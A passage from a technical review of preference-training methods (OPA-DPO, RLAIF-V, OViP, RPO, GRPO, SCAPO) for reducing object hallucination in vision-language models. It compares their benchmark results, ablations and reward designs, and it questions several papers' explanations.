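|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 7.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| DPO without the fine-tuning step | 22.6% | 3.8% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning step only | 23.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
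| OPA-DPO (both) | 11.6% | 2.2% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.4% | 16.0% |

RLAIF-V held the previous best results among such methods. According to the paper's abstract, OPA-DPO reduced hallucination by an additional 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench. Those figures are the differences between the last two rows, 4.6 and 3 percentage points, divided by the untrained model's rates. Relative to RLAIF-V's rates, the reductions are 28% and 19%. Object HalBench has 300 images, so 3 points is nine answers, a difference that chance could explain. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, where 38% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 45% for OPA-DPO.

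OPA-DPO used 4,800 samples and RLAIF-V 16,000, but the samples are not equivalent. Each OPA-DPO sample includes a correction and a sentence-by-sentence assessment from GPT-4V, as well as an answer that the RLAIF-V project had already selected. OPA-DPO therefore needs few prompts, but it may not need less supervision in total.

Later papers give somewhat different numbers for the same 7B model. Yu, Xu and colleagues list OPA-DPO at 11.4% on AMBER and 14.0% on Object HalBench, with 45.5% coverage. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, list 13.7% and 8.6% on the same benchmarks. Their method, ViPSy, reached 9.6% and 4.0%, so OPA-DPO no longer has the best results.

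OPA-DPO lowered coverage by 3.7 points. This drop can't explain OPA-DPO's advantage over DPO alone, which had practically the same coverage and twice the AMBER rate, but it does weaken the comparison with the untrained model. Long and colleagues' Caption Score, applied to these averages, falls from 66.2% for the untrained model to 64.3% with OPA-DPO, while the fine-tuning step alone raises it to 67.7%. By this measure, OPA-DPO made the descriptions more cautious but not better.

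On POPE's adversarial questions, the trained model answered "yes" less often. Precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. The LLaVA-Bench score rose only slightly, from 83.0 to 83.2.

Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO* describes the result as a conservative strategy that pays less attention to ambiguous or less relevant details. But some of the omitted details matter. In one of the paper's examples, a young man sits on concrete steps looking at his phone. The OPA-DPO model leaves out the phone but mentions his sweatshirt, his backpack and the graffiti on the steps.

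### On-policy data or extra supervised training?

The fine-tuning step makes the corrections more probable before DPO, as intended, but it also trains the model on accurate descriptions. Supervised training on such descriptions might reduce hallucination even if it doesn't make DPO more effective.

Separate results for each step help distinguish these effects. If fine-tuning helps DPO learn, DPO should remove a larger share of the remaining hallucinations after fine-tuning than without it. Yang and colleagues tested two LLaVA-1.5 models, and the supplement to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* adds two LLaVA-OneVision models trained on 2,400 samples. The table gives the share of AMBER answers that contain a hallucination, and its last two columns give DPO's relative reduction of that share.

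| Model | Untrained | DPO only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Reduction from DPO without fine-tuning | Reduction from DPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 11.6% | 35% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 12.8% | 14% | 40% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 73.7% | 71.2% | 53.1% | 39.9% | 3% | 25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 73.3% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 25.0% | 7% | 24% |

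DPO reduced the hallucination rate by a larger proportion after fine-tuning in all four models. This supports Yang and colleagues, although for LLaVA-1.5-7B the effect depends on the measure. DPO lowered that model's rate by 12.1 percentage points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the effects of the two steps were roughly additive. On Object HalBench, DPO's relative reduction for the same model was slightly smaller after fine-tuning, at 54% instead of 59%.

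Much of the reduction in hallucination came from the fine-tuning before DPO. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fine-tuning accounts for 40.6 of the 48.3 points by which the hallucination rate fell. It also accounts for most of the drop in coverage, which went from 72.9% to 63.5% after fine-tuning and to 61.2% after DPO. Yang and colleagues note that this model tends to write long, redundant answers. Imitating other descriptions probably made its answers shorter, which has little to do with whether DPO's data is on-policy.

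However, more supervised training alone would probably not have matched OPA-DPO. Adding training samples did little for the model after fine-tuning but clearly improved it after DPO. Increasing the samples from 2,400 to 4,800 lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER after DPO from 15.1% to 11.6%.

Measurements of how far each step moved the model raise doubts about the explanation. Yang and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities on 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. For the 7B model, the average KL per token was 0.039 nats after DPO alone and 0.276 after fine-tuning alone. DPO also left the average log-probability of the revised answers almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the KL constraint holds DPO back.

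But if that constraint were the obstacle, DPO should have moved the model further after fine-tuning removed it. Instead, it moved the model less, by 0.025 nats per token, and still halved the AMBER rate. The fading-gradient explanation doesn't fit well either, because a gain of 40 nats on a 100-token answer would raise its average log-probability by an easily visible 0.4 per token. A simpler possibility is that DPO moved the model only a little because its learning rate was one twentieth of the rate for fine-tuning. The paper reports no DPO runs at higher learning rates to test this.

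Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO when a dataset's answers come from an unavailable model. A cleaner test of OPA-DPO, which Yang and colleagues did not run, would fine-tune one copy of the model on the corrections and another on equally accurate descriptions of different images, then run the same DPO on both. If the first copy did better, it would be hard to attribute the advantage to supervised training in general.

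### Changing only who writes the answers

Other experiments vary the source of the answers more directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one round on pairs whose preferred answers came from existing datasets. In the second round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a classifier selected one without hallucinations as the preferred answer and one with them as the rejected answer. For comparison, they ran another version of the second round with the same rejected answers but took the preferred ones from the datasets. Both versions used the ordinary DPO loss.

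| Preferred answers in the second round | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | 48.7% | 50% |
| From the datasets | 24.3% | 48% |
| From the model itself | 13.7% | 34% |

This ablation is better evidence for on-policy data than OPA-DPO's own results, because it involves no additional supervised training. Training on the datasets' answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so the model did learn from them. The reason for the remaining difference is less clear, because the datasets' answers also differ from the model's own in style and length, and DPO may learn those differences instead of the facts. The ablation also doesn't report coverage.

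Nam and Jeong had different models write candidate answers, giving each the same images and the same hints about their content. A judge then chose the best and worst answer for each image. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the answers for its own training, the average of five hallucination scores fell from 25.2 to 3.7. With answers from three stronger models, including GPT-5 mini, it fell only to between 11.2 and 16.0, so using a stronger model didn't make up for the mismatch. Both answers in those pairs came from the other model, so part of the difference may come from rejected answers with errors that LLaVA wouldn't make. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to injected errors, and it applies even if LLaVA would be likely to write the preferred answers.

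*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that answers edited by people or models still contain some text the policy would not write. This may be true even of light edits, but none of these experiments tests how much it matters for minimal corrections like RLHF-V's.

On-policy answers are not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy and off-policy answers on text-only models, using the same preference model to label every pair. The table gives the change in each model's win rate against reference answers, in percentage points.

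| Model | DPO on the dataset's answers | DPO on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr's large first-round gain from answers it hadn't written is another counterexample to the strict claim. In a second round, Zephyr's own answers became more useful, adding 12.5 points compared with 3.0 from the dataset's answers. Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers from elsewhere and benefits more from its own once it is good enough. OPA-DPO and Yu, Xu and colleagues' method both follow this order, starting with answers from outside the model.

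## RLAIF-V and OViP: renewing preference pairs as the model changes

A preference pair that suits a model at the start of DPO may suit it less by the end, because training changes the answers the model gives. Iterative DPO therefore samples new answers from the current model and labels them before each round of training. Online DPO does this throughout training, as in Apple's experiments with a 34B judge.

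These methods are a compromise between training on fixed pairs and full reinforcement learning. They keep DPO's simple loss and need no critic, but they must keep generating and labelling answers. On LLaVA-1.5, the base model in most of the experiments below, new pairs usually worked better than old ones, provided the labels were accurate.

### What fixed pairs leave out

In the invented kitchen, an oven stands beside the sink. Suppose a dataset contains only pairs with "an oven" chosen and "a refrigerator" rejected. The table shows two policies that DPO could produce from the same reference model.

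| Answer to "What is beside the sink?" | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oven (correct) | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.30 |
| A refrigerator | 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| A dishwasher | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both policies make "oven" three times as probable as "refrigerator", so they have the same DPO loss, even though policy A is wrong 32.5% of the time and policy B 70%. The dataset has no pair about dishwashers, so the loss doesn't penalize policy B for mentioning one. Most new samples from policy B would mention a dishwasher, and a judge could then mark that as an error.

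Song and colleagues treat this as a problem of coverage, by which they mean how well a dataset represents the answers a policy might give, not how many of an image's objects an answer mentions. They prove that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data represents all possible answers. Online reinforcement learning needs data only about answers from policies near the reference model, because measuring the KL penalty on fresh samples keeps it in that region. In the example, the KL is 0.33 nats for policy A and 0.90 for policy B, so the penalty favours policy A even without a label for "dishwasher". Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh, unlabelled answers.

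Experiments on text models also favoured online training. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for online methods that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain by itself. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing good answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can shift probability to answers outside its data, as policy B does. Carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every task tested, from dialogue to programming.

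Other text results are more mixed. PPO did worse than DPO in two of Ahmadian and colleagues' three tests, and Sun, Li and colleagues later found that in its first round, a model can learn more from other models' answers than from its own.

### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

Several of the researchers behind RLHF-V went on to replace its human corrections with automatic labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used iterative DPO with labels from open models only. One round has five steps:

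1. The current model writes several answers to each of 4,000 prompts, using the same settings but different random seeds.
2. A small language model splits each answer into separate claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Is there a bowl on the table?"
3. A vision-language model looks at the image and answers each question. A claim fails if "no" gets a higher probability than "yes".
4. The program scores each answer by its number of failed claims, with fewer being better. It pairs answers with different scores and keeps at most two pairs per prompt.
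5. DPO makes four passes over the pairs. The resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

Counting failed claims favours short answers, which have fewer chances to be wrong. To limit this bias, Yu, Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the average length difference was under one word. They also tried scoring by the share of failed claims, which should be fairer to long answers. The model trained this way hallucinated objects in 27.1% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 13.3% for the model trained using the count. One possible reason is that adding obvious truths to an answer lowers its share of failed claims without removing any errors.

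RLAIF-V ran four rounds, with 16,000 prompts in total, in two setups. LLaVA 1.5-7B learned from the judgements of LLaVA-NeXT-34B (also called LLaVA 1.6-34B), the same judge as in Apple's online DPO. OmniLMM-12B judged its own answers. The human evaluation used the same 146 prompts as RLHF-V's.

| | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object | Human evaluation, answers with any hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
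|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5-7B after RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, its judge | 12.6% | 53.4% | 34.4% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 36.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B after RLAIF-V | 4.5% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 28.1% |

The 7B model ended up hallucinating less than its judge. This is possible because answering one yes/no question about an image is easier than writing a whole description without errors. OmniLMM's result shows that the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model, although OmniLMM improved on only four of the 96 answers in MMHal-Bench.

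In the human evaluation, the first version of *RLAIF-V* reported a larger relative reduction for the 7B model, 42.1% instead of 33.7%. Its description of the method doesn't include the length filter. The filter may have made the model somewhat less accurate by stopping it from shortening its answers, though the two versions could differ in other ways.

These results are for the models after four rounds, so they don't show what each round added. About nine tenths of the computing time for the 7B model went into generating and labelling the answers rather than training.

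### What made RLAIF-V's pairs work

Two ablations on LLaVA 1.5-7B test the source of the answers and the quality of the labels separately. The source ablation uses the prompts from the released RLHF-V dataset. When the model was trained on that dataset's human-corrected pairs, 28.5% of its Object HalBench answers contained a hallucinated object. Training on pairs of LLaVA's own answers instead gave a rate of 10.1%. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept LLaVA's rejected answers but used the human-corrected ones as the preferred answers, the rate rose to 25.7%.

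This matches the experiment in which Yu, Xu and colleagues changed only the preferred answers. In both cases, carefully written answers from elsewhere were less useful than the model's own good answers.

LLaVA 1.5-7B wrote none of the answers in the RLHF-V dataset, which is another disadvantage of using it for this model. Muffin wrote 38.7% of them and the original LLaVA 28.8%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that these two models make different mistakes from LLaVA 1.5-7B. The two models' scores across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench barely correlate with LLaVA 1.5-7B's (−0.09 and −0.08), but eight averages of twelve questions each are too few to establish that the mistakes differ.

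The other ablation varies the labels.

| Source of the labels | Pairs where people accept the label | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one score per answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, in the VLFeedback dataset | 92.3% | 37.9% |

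Training on fresh answers barely reduced hallucination when the 34B model scored each answer as a whole. People accepted two thirds of its labels, but this overstates the labels' quality because people also accepted a label when the two answers were equally good. When the same model scored each claim separately, its labels were accurate enough to cut the hallucination rate by more than half. Scoring claims separately may also explain why OmniLMM could learn from its own judgements while LLaVA 1.6-7B, which judged whole answers in Apple's experiment, could not.

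Pairs from one model can still help another. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used the data from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA 1.5. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself, perhaps because those models had more errors to remove. The result is further evidence against the strict claim that pairs must come from the model being trained.

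The trained model can also score new answers, using DPO's implicit reward divided by the answer's length. Choosing the best of 32 answers this way lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate in the human evaluation from 44.5% to 39.7%. Without the division by length, the reward favours short answers. Among LLaVA 1.5-7B's answers, those selected without the division were 7.7 words shorter than average, while those selected with it were 3.9 words longer.

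### OViP: new pairs during training

The first version of *RLAIF-V* explains that its preference pairs change only between rounds because collecting labels at every step would take a lot of resources and make training unstable. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, collects labels during training.

For each prompt, the current model writes 16 answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, compares each one with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 10. OViP pairs an answer that scores at least 6 with one that scores at most 4, if their scores also differ by more than twice the standard deviation of the 16 scores. If no such pair exists and the worst answer scores below 5, the reference answer serves as the preferred one. The pairs go into a buffer, from which training draws batches of 16.

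OViP also creates a contrasting image for each pair. The language model describes a scene that fits the worse answer, and an image generator draws it. If the worse answer mentions a refrigerator beside the sink, the new image might show a kitchen with a refrigerator there. The loss is the sum of a text term, which is ordinary DPO, and an image term. With R again the implicit reward, m the real image and m′ the generated one, the image term is

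−log σ( R(y⁺, m) − R(y⁺, m′) )

It trains the model to assign the correct description a higher probability given the real kitchen than given the one with a refrigerator. Unlike the masked copy in OPA-DPO's image term, the generated image targets a particular mistake.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on prompts from OPA-DPO's dataset. They combined five benchmarks into a Hallucination Reduction Index (HRI). On each benchmark, a method's score is proportional to its improvement, with 2 points for the improvement OViP makes after two passes over the data. OViP after two passes scores 10 by definition.

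| Training | AMBER, hallucinated share of mentions | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object | LLaVA-Bench | HRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 57.2 | 0 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.6% | 56.7 | 1.65 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.9% | 48.7% | 27.1% | 56.4 | 1.31 |
| GRPO, two passes | 4.8% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 58.7 | 6.75 |
| OViP, one pass | 4.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% | 63.1 | 9.58 |
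| OViP, two passes | 4.0% | 51.6% | 29.5% | 60.9 | 10.00 |

DPO on fixed pairs produced lower hallucination rates than either online method, OViP or GRPO. But it scored far lower on the HRI, which uses measures that combine accuracy with coverage, because its coverage fell while theirs rose. Iterative DPO did no better than ordinary DPO here, unlike in RLAIF-V.

OViP's lead over GRPO comes almost entirely from LLaVA-Bench, which has only 60 questions and measures general helpfulness. Without that benchmark, one pass of OViP scores 6.4 and two passes of GRPO score 5.9. Both online methods still do much better than DPO on fixed pairs, which scores 1.9.

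### Online and offline training on the same model

The fixed pairs in that table came from an existing dataset, so DPO's answers differed from OViP's in both source and age. In a fairer test, Liu and colleagues sampled and filtered LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers before training and compared this offline version with one that sampled during training. After one pass, online training scored at least 4 HRI points higher, both with DPO's loss alone and with OViP's full loss. If the gain were spread evenly over the five benchmarks, 4 points would correspond to 0.3 points on MMHal-Bench's six-point scale and 0.8 on the measure that combines AMBER's accuracy and coverage.

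That is good evidence that fresh answers themselves help, since both versions started with answers from the same model and used the same losses. Online DPO also kept coverage above 50%, whereas earlier offline methods on similar data had lowered coverage.

The difference grew with more training. In a second pass, methods without online sampling lost some of their earlier gains, and the drop was severe with the external dataset. The online methods kept improving overall, although online DPO got worse at first. Liu and colleagues attribute this early drop to the model's narrow range of answers, which gives DPO little to learn from until training widens that range.

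Part of OViP's success comes from the contrasting images rather than from online sampling. In an ablation on answers sampled just before training, the HRI was 4.3 with both terms, 4.2 with the image term alone and −2.3 with the text term alone. (This ablation rescales the index, so its values aren't comparable with those in the table.) How the images were made mattered less. The score was 9.8 with random crops of the real image, 9.2 with images generated before training and 10.9 with images generated during training.

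Differences of about a point may be noise. OViP's published image term also includes a part that scores the answer without any image, but this part cancels out under the paper's settings, leaving the formula above. Liu and colleagues' ablation nevertheless reports separate MMHal-Bench scores for the versions with and without it, 2.35 and 2.17. If both runs used the standard settings, that gap is due to chance alone.

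### A classifier instead of a ranking

The preferred answer in a pair can still contain a hallucination. If one kitchen description invents a bowl and another invents a bowl and a refrigerator, RLAIF-V ranks the first higher, and DPO may then make the model more likely to mention the nonexistent bowl. Yu, Xu and colleagues avoid this with a classifier that detects only whether an answer contains any hallucination.

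The classifier is a Qwen2-VL-7B model trained on 8,400 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labelled those answers by comparing them with reference answers. The classifier also receives a reference answer along with the image. The model being trained gives five answers to each prompt. The answer with the lowest estimated chance of hallucination becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. If all five estimates fall on the same side of 50%, the program discards the prompt.

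Discarding those prompts removes almost half of the pairs and improves the result. On Object HalBench, 19.0% of the model's answers contained a hallucinated object when the prompts were kept, compared with 13.7% when they were discarded. On MMHal-Bench, keeping them raised the hallucination rate from the untrained model's 61% to 65%, while discarding them lowered it to 34%. Training on fresh answers can therefore make a model worse when even the preferred answer is bad.

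This project does report separate results for its two rounds. The Object HalBench rate fell from 55.0% to 48.7% after the first round, which took its preferred answers from datasets, and to 12.3% after the second, which used the model's own answers. The source of the answers doesn't explain all of the difference, because the second round made five passes over its data and the first made only one. The version of the second round that used answers from datasets reached 24.3%, which suggests that the additional training accounts for much of the drop.

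The model with the 12.3% rate was also trained with a modified DPO loss. Each pair gets an extra weight of 1 if the model's implicit rewards for the two answers are equal, 0.75 if they differ by 2, and close to 0.5 if they differ by much more. DPO already gives little weight to pairs the model has learned, so the extra weight mainly affects pairs where the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, some of which may be mislabeled. Without the extra weight, the rate was 13.7%, a difference of four answers out of 300.

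Yu, Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument for on-policy data is weaker than their experimental evidence. Their proof that a dominant hallucinated word stays dominant assumes ordinary supervised training of the model's last layer, not DPO. The proof also doesn't depend on who wrote the training example, so the same conclusion would hold for an example the model wrote itself.

### Reflective Preference Optimization: making the two answers differ

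Two samples from one model often share the same mistakes, and DPO can't teach the model to avoid a mistake that appears in both. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* addresses this by giving the model a hint before it writes the preferred answer.

The model first describes the image. GPT-4V compares the description with a reference answer and writes a short hint about the main error, such as "check the appliance beside the sink". The model describes the image again with the hint in its instructions. The new description becomes the preferred response, and the original becomes the rejected one. DPO scores both without the hint, and an additional loss term trains the model to answer without hints as it would with them.

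The paper uses KL divergence to measure how much the two answers in a pair differ. The average was 0.293 for pairs made with hints, 0.172 for pairs of ordinary samples and 0.153 for pairs with externally corrected answers. But a larger difference isn't necessarily a better signal. RLHF-V's corrections worked because they changed little besides the errors.

The theory behind the method also has a gap in its claim that two ordinary samples give DPO a weak signal because the model assigns them similar probabilities. DPO compares each probability with the reference model's, so every pair starts with an implicit reward difference of zero and a weight of 0.5, however similar its answers are. The problem with similar answers is instead that they share errors.

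The preferred answers are also not fully on-policy, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose the model writes "oven" 80% of the time with the hint and 2% of the time without it. The model produces the wording itself, but it would rarely have written that answer without the hint.

The paper trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,000 examples and varied the source of the preferred answers.

| Preferred answer | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
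|---|---|---|
| Model's own, with a hint from GPT-4V | 10.5% | 49.5% |
| Model's own, with a hint from Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.0% | 48.7% |
| Model's own, without a hint | 14.5% | 46.4% |
| Reference answer | 16.1% | 44.3% |

The ranking was the same with the 13B model. Hints from a small open model worked nearly as well as GPT-4V's, so the method doesn't depend on an expensive judge. Whether greater contrast explains the improvement is less clear. A hint also carries information from the reference answer that an ordinary second sample lacks, and this probably makes the preferred answer more accurate.

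### Do the image experiments agree with the text-model results?

These papers all found that the source of the answers matters. When RLAIF-V, RPO, and Yu, Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own preferred answers with ones from people or datasets, the hallucination rate was 1.5 to 2.5 times as high. OViP's comparison of online and offline sampling found a difference in the same direction as Tang, Guo and colleagues' results.

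In the kitchen example, policy B replaces one hallucination with another. Fixed pairs fell short differently in OViP's experiments, where DPO on them did remove hallucinations, but the model also mentioned fewer real objects. Long and colleagues' Caption Score helps interpret the reported reductions because it combines hallucinations and real objects mentioned. The scores below are calculated from each project's AMBER averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with RLAIF-V's taken from Yu, Xu and colleagues' comparison.

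| Method | Hallucinated share of mentions | Coverage | Caption Score | Caption Score of the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.0% | 50.4% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 2.4% | 48.6% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| RPO | 2.0% | 49.5% | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| OViP, one pass | 4.0% | 51.1% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

OViP removed the fewest hallucinations of the four and is the only one to clearly improve this score. RPO's result depends on model size. Its 13B version raised coverage from 51.9% to 53.3% and the Caption Score from 66.7% to 69.0%.

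None of these projects tested PPO, so they don't show whether it outperforms DPO for images, as Xu, Fu and colleagues' ranking would suggest. The nearest evidence is OViP's GRPO run, which scored better than DPO on the combined index but produced answers with more hallucinated objects.

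## A 2026 test of GRPO against DPO on Qwen2.5-VL

In OViP's experiments on LLaVA-1.5, GRPO kept more of the real objects in the answers than DPO did. Long and colleagues found the reverse when they trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with four offline and four online methods. After GRPO, the model's descriptions left out many objects that it used to mention correctly, which did not happen after DPO. Their own online method, SCAPO, which rewards each part of a sentence separately, scored highest on image descriptions.

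The test is a limited comparison of online and offline training because its main score depends more on coverage than on hallucination, and because much of SCAPO's lead comes from unusually complete object labels.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO. Like RLOO, it samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, so it needs no critic. An answer's advantage is

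Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the answer receives this advantage. The update uses PPO's clipped probability ratio, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

The table applies the formula to four descriptions of the invented kitchen, which has eight labelled objects but no refrigerator or bowl. It compares rewarding the share of mentioned objects that are in the kitchen with rewarding the Caption Score, the harmonic mean of that share and coverage.

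| Description | Real objects | False objects | Share real | Advantage | Caption Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 2 | none | 1.00 | +0.93 | 0.40 | −1.58 |
| Short | 4 | none | 1.00 | +0.93 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Long | 7 | refrigerator | 0.88 | −0.41 | 0.88 | +0.99 |
| Long | 7 | refrigerator, bowl | 0.78 | −1.45 | 0.82 | +0.72 |

If the reward is the share of mentioned objects that are real, the two short descriptions tie for best. The knife, the cup and the sink appear only in the long descriptions, so GRPO makes the model less likely to mention them, although all three are in the kitchen. The Caption Score favours the long descriptions so strongly that GRPO makes the model more likely to mention the refrigerator, which is not in the kitchen.

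Both problems arise because GRPO gives true and false statements in one answer the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related family of training methods, lists this difficulty in crediting individual tokens as a general limitation of GRPO.

GRPO also averages the loss within each answer, so a token in a long answer counts less than one in a short answer. The variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO change this weighting, and Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation.

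### The scores

The four online methods learned from the same object labels. The offline methods learned from pairs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own answers, which a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had judged. Besides DPO and OPA-DPO, the offline methods included mDPO and SymMPO, two other DPO variants for models that take images. The expanded labels in the table cover 160 kinds of object instead of COCO's 80.

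| Training | AMBER Caption Score | COCO Caption Score | COCO Caption Score, expanded labels | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 82.9 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 85.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 | 83.8 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 83.1 |
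| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 87.4 |

GRPO and its two variants scored well below the untrained model on all three sets of descriptions. Apart from SCAPO, only DPO improved all three, but it did much worse on yes/no questions.

The Caption Score is a poor measure of how much hallucination a method removed. On AMBER, the untrained model covered 64.0% of the objects, and 4.9% of its mentions were false. Removing every false mention without changing coverage would raise its score only from 76.5 to 78.0. Near that starting point, raising coverage by one point improves the score about 2.2 times as much as reducing hallucination by one point.

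Long and colleagues don't report separate hallucination and coverage rates for DPO or the GRPO baselines, but the scores limit the possible values. If GRPO's hallucination rate on AMBER was between zero and the untrained model's 4.9%, its coverage must have been about 54% or 55%. By the same calculation, DAPO's coverage was about 44% or 45%. DPO's coverage must have increased on the expanded COCO labels, because a model with the original coverage could score at most 67.1, even with no hallucinations.

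The GRPO model's descriptions also contained less information on FaithScore, a benchmark that doesn't depend on a fixed list of objects. It uses a language model to split each answer into separate facts and check them. Detailed descriptions contained 41.6 facts on average before training, 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. The remaining facts were more often correct, so GRPO made the descriptions more accurate but removed about a quarter of their content.

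OPA-DPO's low score is surprising because the method had clearly outperformed plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5. When its hallucination rate was no higher than the untrained model's, it covered only 51% to 53% of AMBER's objects. The answers in this experiment came from the model itself, so there was less mismatch for OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step to correct. That step may mainly have shortened the model's answers, as it probably did with LLaVA-OneVision.

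### Why GRPO said less

Long and colleagues split the untrained model's answers into parts at boundaries within sentences. The answers averaged 6.4 parts, of which 3.5 mentioned only real objects and 0.8 mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. When GRPO gives such an answer a negative advantage because of one false part, it also makes several true parts less likely, and the model can avoid the penalty most reliably by saying less.

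The choice of reward matters as much as how it is shared out. Two different rewards led to the two failures in the kitchen example. Penalizing each answer's hallucination rate made coverage collapse. Rewarding each answer's Caption Score instead raised coverage, but also raised the hallucination rate to 17%.

The paper doesn't explain how the GRPO baselines in the main table turned object labels into one reward per answer. These baselines lost coverage, as did the model trained with the hallucination penalty, whereas training with the Caption Score reward increased it. GRPO's poor result may therefore be partly due to the choice of reward rather than the algorithm.

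A single reward for the whole answer can also work. When Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with the same harmonic mean, hallucination fell sharply and coverage hardly changed. PPO's critic may have helped locate the errors, and the starting point probably mattered too. InstructBLIP began with 73% of its mentions correct and 71% coverage. Because these were nearly equal, the harmonic mean gave them nearly equal weight. On the expanded COCO labels, Qwen2.5-VL began with 88% of its mentions correct and 50.5% coverage. At those values, a point of coverage counts about three times as much as a point of accuracy, so the formula mostly rewarded Qwen2.5-VL for mentioning more objects.

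### How SCAPO rewards each part of a sentence

SCAPO stands for subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimization. A program splits each answer into parts, looks up the objects in each part, and assigns one reward per part. With the published settings, the rewards are:

- −1 if the part mentions any object that is not in the image
- +1 if it mentions no false object and at least one real object for the first time
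- 0 if it only repeats real objects from earlier parts
- −0.1 if it mentions no labelled object

For the long kitchen description from the introduction, SCAPO and GRPO would assign these advantages. GRPO's values come from the reward for the share of real objects.

| Part of the description | SCAPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is cutting bread with a knife at a table, | +1 | −1.45 |
| next to a cup and a bowl. | −1 | −1.45 |
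| A cat sleeps on a chair, | +1 | −1.45 |
| and a refrigerator stands beside the sink. | −1 | −1.45 |

SCAPO makes mentions of the woman and the cat more likely and mentions of the bowl and refrigerator less likely. It still penalises the cup and the sink, which share a part with a false object. It also discourages true statements about anything outside the vocabulary, such as yellow walls, because a part without labelled objects loses 0.1. About a third of the parts in the untrained model's answers had no labelled objects.

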